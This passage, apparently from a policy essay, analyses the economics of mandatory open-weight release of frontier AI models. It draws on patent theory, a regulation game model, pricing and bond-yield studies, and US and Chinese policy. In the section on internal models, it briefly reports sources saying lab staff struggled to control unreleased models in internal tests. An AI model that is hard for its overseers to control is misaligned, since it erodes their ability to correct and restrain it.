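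Real frontier models may be in that position. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing needed to serve customers cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. So it probably did not recover the cost of GPT-5 during the model's four months as flagship, even though it was not required to publish anything. The estimate is rough because some of that research also went into later models, and the spending can't be cleanly divided between them.

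A published model competes with its successors, so a release rule at 12 months could cost a developer money even if it had replaced the model long before then, as OpenAI had with GPT-5. If free copies of last year's model cut the new model's margin by a fifth, the developer in the example needs 17 months to recover its costs, and publication after 12 months means a loss of $139 million. The figures are the same if, instead, one expensive training run in five fails.

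A head start and customer loyalty may protect some of a developer's returns after publication. Scherer (2015), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, simulated firms with no patents, protected only by customer loyalty and the time rivals needed to imitate them. Where firms invested and kept at least 30% of the market, they spent about 86% of the socially best amount on research, compared with 87% under the best patent terms. The cases in which no level of research was profitable all came in the smallest market. If the developer in the example kept 30% of its margin after publication, its loss from release at six months would fall from $297 million to $58 million.

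However, Scherer assumed that imitation takes two to four years, whereas open models now trail closed ones by months. He also cites calculations in which the best patent life averaged 21.2 years for a lone inventor, but 0.8 years when competing inventors spend the whole profit on racing each other. Frontier developers are racing, which suggests a short period of protection.

Protection can be too short to serve the public. According to *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term*, a reply to Nordhaus, a very short patent term delays invention so much that lengthening it brings forward both the invention and the date when anyone can use it freely. Until the term reaches that minimum, the public loses nothing from extending it. A six-month wait before a model's release might well be below the minimum.

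### Paying developers to open up, or fining them for staying closed

A developer can ignore a release rule if it can pay the penalty or do without the benefit of complying. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses that choice as a game between a generalist company that owns a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it to a field such as medicine or law.

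The regulator first announces a threshold θ, between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and a penalty p for falling short of it. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper but leaves it with the bill for running the model. For the generalist it means more spending on documentation and safety and less income from subscriptions. In return, the generalist saves on hosting and gains some reputation. It is indifferent between a closed model and one that just meets the threshold when

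p = θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁].

α₀ is the model's original performance, which also sets the cost of opening it, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work. δ is the generalist's share of the revenue. ε is its gain in reputation and c is the cost of hosting, both per unit of performance. The bracket is the net cost to the generalist of opening the model completely. If that cost were $400 million, a rule requiring half-openness would need a penalty above $200 million, and a rule requiring 80% openness would need one above $320 million.

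What happens next depends on how good the model was to begin with.

- With a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off. The specialist improves the model a good deal, and there is more revenue to share. The generalist would not have opened the model unprompted, because the rule also shifts the bargain in its favour.
- With a strong model, the rule produces a better final product but moves money from the generalist to the specialist.
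- If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist pays it and stays closed, so both companies lose and nobody gains any openness. If both are very high, it withdraws the model.

Frontier models are strong by definition, so the happy first case mostly does not apply to them. A benefit that a developer forfeits by staying closed works like a penalty, so protection against distillation would have to be worth more to it than the openness costs. (Qiu and colleagues do not discuss distillation.)

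Their game starts after the generalist has built its model. It can show how a rule changes what companies release and how they adapt it, but not whether anyone would have trained the model knowing the rule was coming, which is Nordhaus's question. They also include no competing generalist, treat more openness as generally good, and leave safety for later work.

### Prices, market share and bond yields

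Customers can use open models for 70% to 90% less than closed models of equal ability, according to two papers cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). A study described in American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* estimates that shifting demand to open models could have saved consumers and businesses $24.8 billion in 2025. Much of that saving would have come out of closed developers' revenue, so the estimate also partly measures how much incentive to invest would be lost.

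*State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models, and found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand to open models. Customers used closed models for valuable work and open models for cheap, high-volume work. By October 2026, the three models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張*. However, token counts do not measure revenue, and OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around.

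The advertised saving can also be misleading. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts and found that the quality of the same model varied sharply between hosts. One host's copy performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but the quality of their output was not reliably better.

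Björkegren looked instead at what investors seem to believe. An earlier study had found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of leading AI models, nearly all of them closed. He added open models, bringing the total to 47 releases, and compared yields over the 15 trading days before and after each one. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. The models' performance and country of origin did not explain the difference.

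Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or to lead many firms to borrow to buy their own computers. Either explanation would fit the case for openness, but the study cannot distinguish between them. Release dates may also have coincided with other news, and in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. Share prices would be better evidence about the incentive to invest. There were hints that AI-related technology companies did worse around open releases, but Björkegren considers those results too noisy to rely on.

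### Who gains when chips are scarce

Once a model's weights are published, different companies can host it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among hosts, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI, pushes prices towards the cost of computing. That holds if the hosts have spare capacity. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens to run and its developer charges $3. After the weights are published, hosts with idle chips would undercut each other until the price was near $2. If every suitable chip were busy, hosts could keep charging $3, and the extra dollar would go to the chips' owners.

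Cloud companies and chip makers therefore stand to gain either way. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft also hosts on its website, argues that open models increase competition and give customers more control. More than 200 organisations have signed it, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* by the investment firm Foundation Capital. Self-interest does not fully explain who signed, since the signatories include OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers would benefit from closer scrutiny of open rivals. Critics such as David Sacks say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain.

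Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as most likely an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and computing and developers build models. Compulsory publication would give a cloud company less reason to finance a developer, because it could host the published model without having paid for any of the research.

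A well-funded rival would also gain a great deal, because it could run the model in its own data centres from the first day and use it to train a competing model. A foreign rival could do the same, and would no longer have to distil the hosted version.

A release law would help a small firm mainly by improving its bargaining position, because the firm could change hosts if the price rose. But it would still rent its chips, often from a company that sells a competing product. The Bell decree helped small companies only where they could find customers, and small AI firms would also have to find computing power. The law would help them more if the government provided some of that computing power.

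### Models that never leave the building

A rule that counts time from launch does not cover a model that is never launched. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on a debate at both companies, and among other AI researchers, about keeping future frontier models internal for safety reasons rather than to avoid disclosure. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources say staff have struggled to control them in internal tests.

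Developers may no longer have to release a model to profit from it. Some people at the labs imagine selling outsiders products for science or business without giving them the underlying model. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an online essay, goes further and suggests that developers could set up their own in-house companies and have the models work for them.

A release law would give developers a commercial reason, in addition to the safety one, to keep a model internal. In the worked example, selling the model brings in $1,500 million if the developer never has to publish it, and $1,076 million if it must publish after a year. If the developer could make $1,200 million by using the model only internally, the law would lead it to do that instead of selling to the public. Inventors made much the same choice when they avoided patenting processes they could keep inside a factory.

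Legislators could make deadlines run from the end of training, or from when staff begin to use the model for real work. That would make sense for a duty to report risks to officials or to admit vetted researchers. It would be a bad way to set the date for publishing weights, because developers consider some of these models too dangerous to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a good reason to inspect such models but not to publish them.

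### Openness without a mandate

No disclosure law compelled the companies behind the leading open models to release them. In China, openness is partly state strategy. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that Beijing had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the aim as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

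Those subsidies weaken the comparison between open and closed prices. A model that sells for 80% less because a government covers part of the cost is not proof that an unsubsidised company could match that price. Openness adopted for strategic reasons can also end when the strategy changes. The committee reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated as quickly as any others.

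Washington has considered both restricting open models and promoting American ones. In July, the White House and Congress were looking at proposals to ban or severely limit open models like Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). On 1 September, a House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department identify what stops people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups to spread them, and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. It appears to be the bill that PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists as introduced five days before the vote.

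Evans's summary of the bill includes no requirement that developers publish anything and no payment for those that do. In November the chairmen of the two House committees went further, 何 reports, asking the government to open national computing resources to American companies that build open-weight models and to buy those models for its own agencies.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that developers that claim an antitrust exemption to cooperate against theft and distillation should, in return, have to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Predictability matters because businesses find it hard to plan around voluntary, one-off releases.

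This is close to a patent bargain, and it calls for "capable" versions, which presumably need not be the flagship. That makes it cheaper for developers, which is necessary because permission to share information about attackers is probably not worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The bill that Schiff and Banks announced in July would grant a similar exemption without requiring any openness. If it passes first, Congress will no longer be able to offer that exemption in exchange for openness.

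Public money avoids some of these difficulties because it rewards the developer without relying on exclusivity. In the worked example, a grant of $297 million would let the developer publish after six months and break even. If it were free to refuse, it would demand about $800 million, the amount it could still earn by staying closed. Compelling it to publish for the smaller grant would therefore save taxpayers about $500 million, at the expense of the developer's investors.
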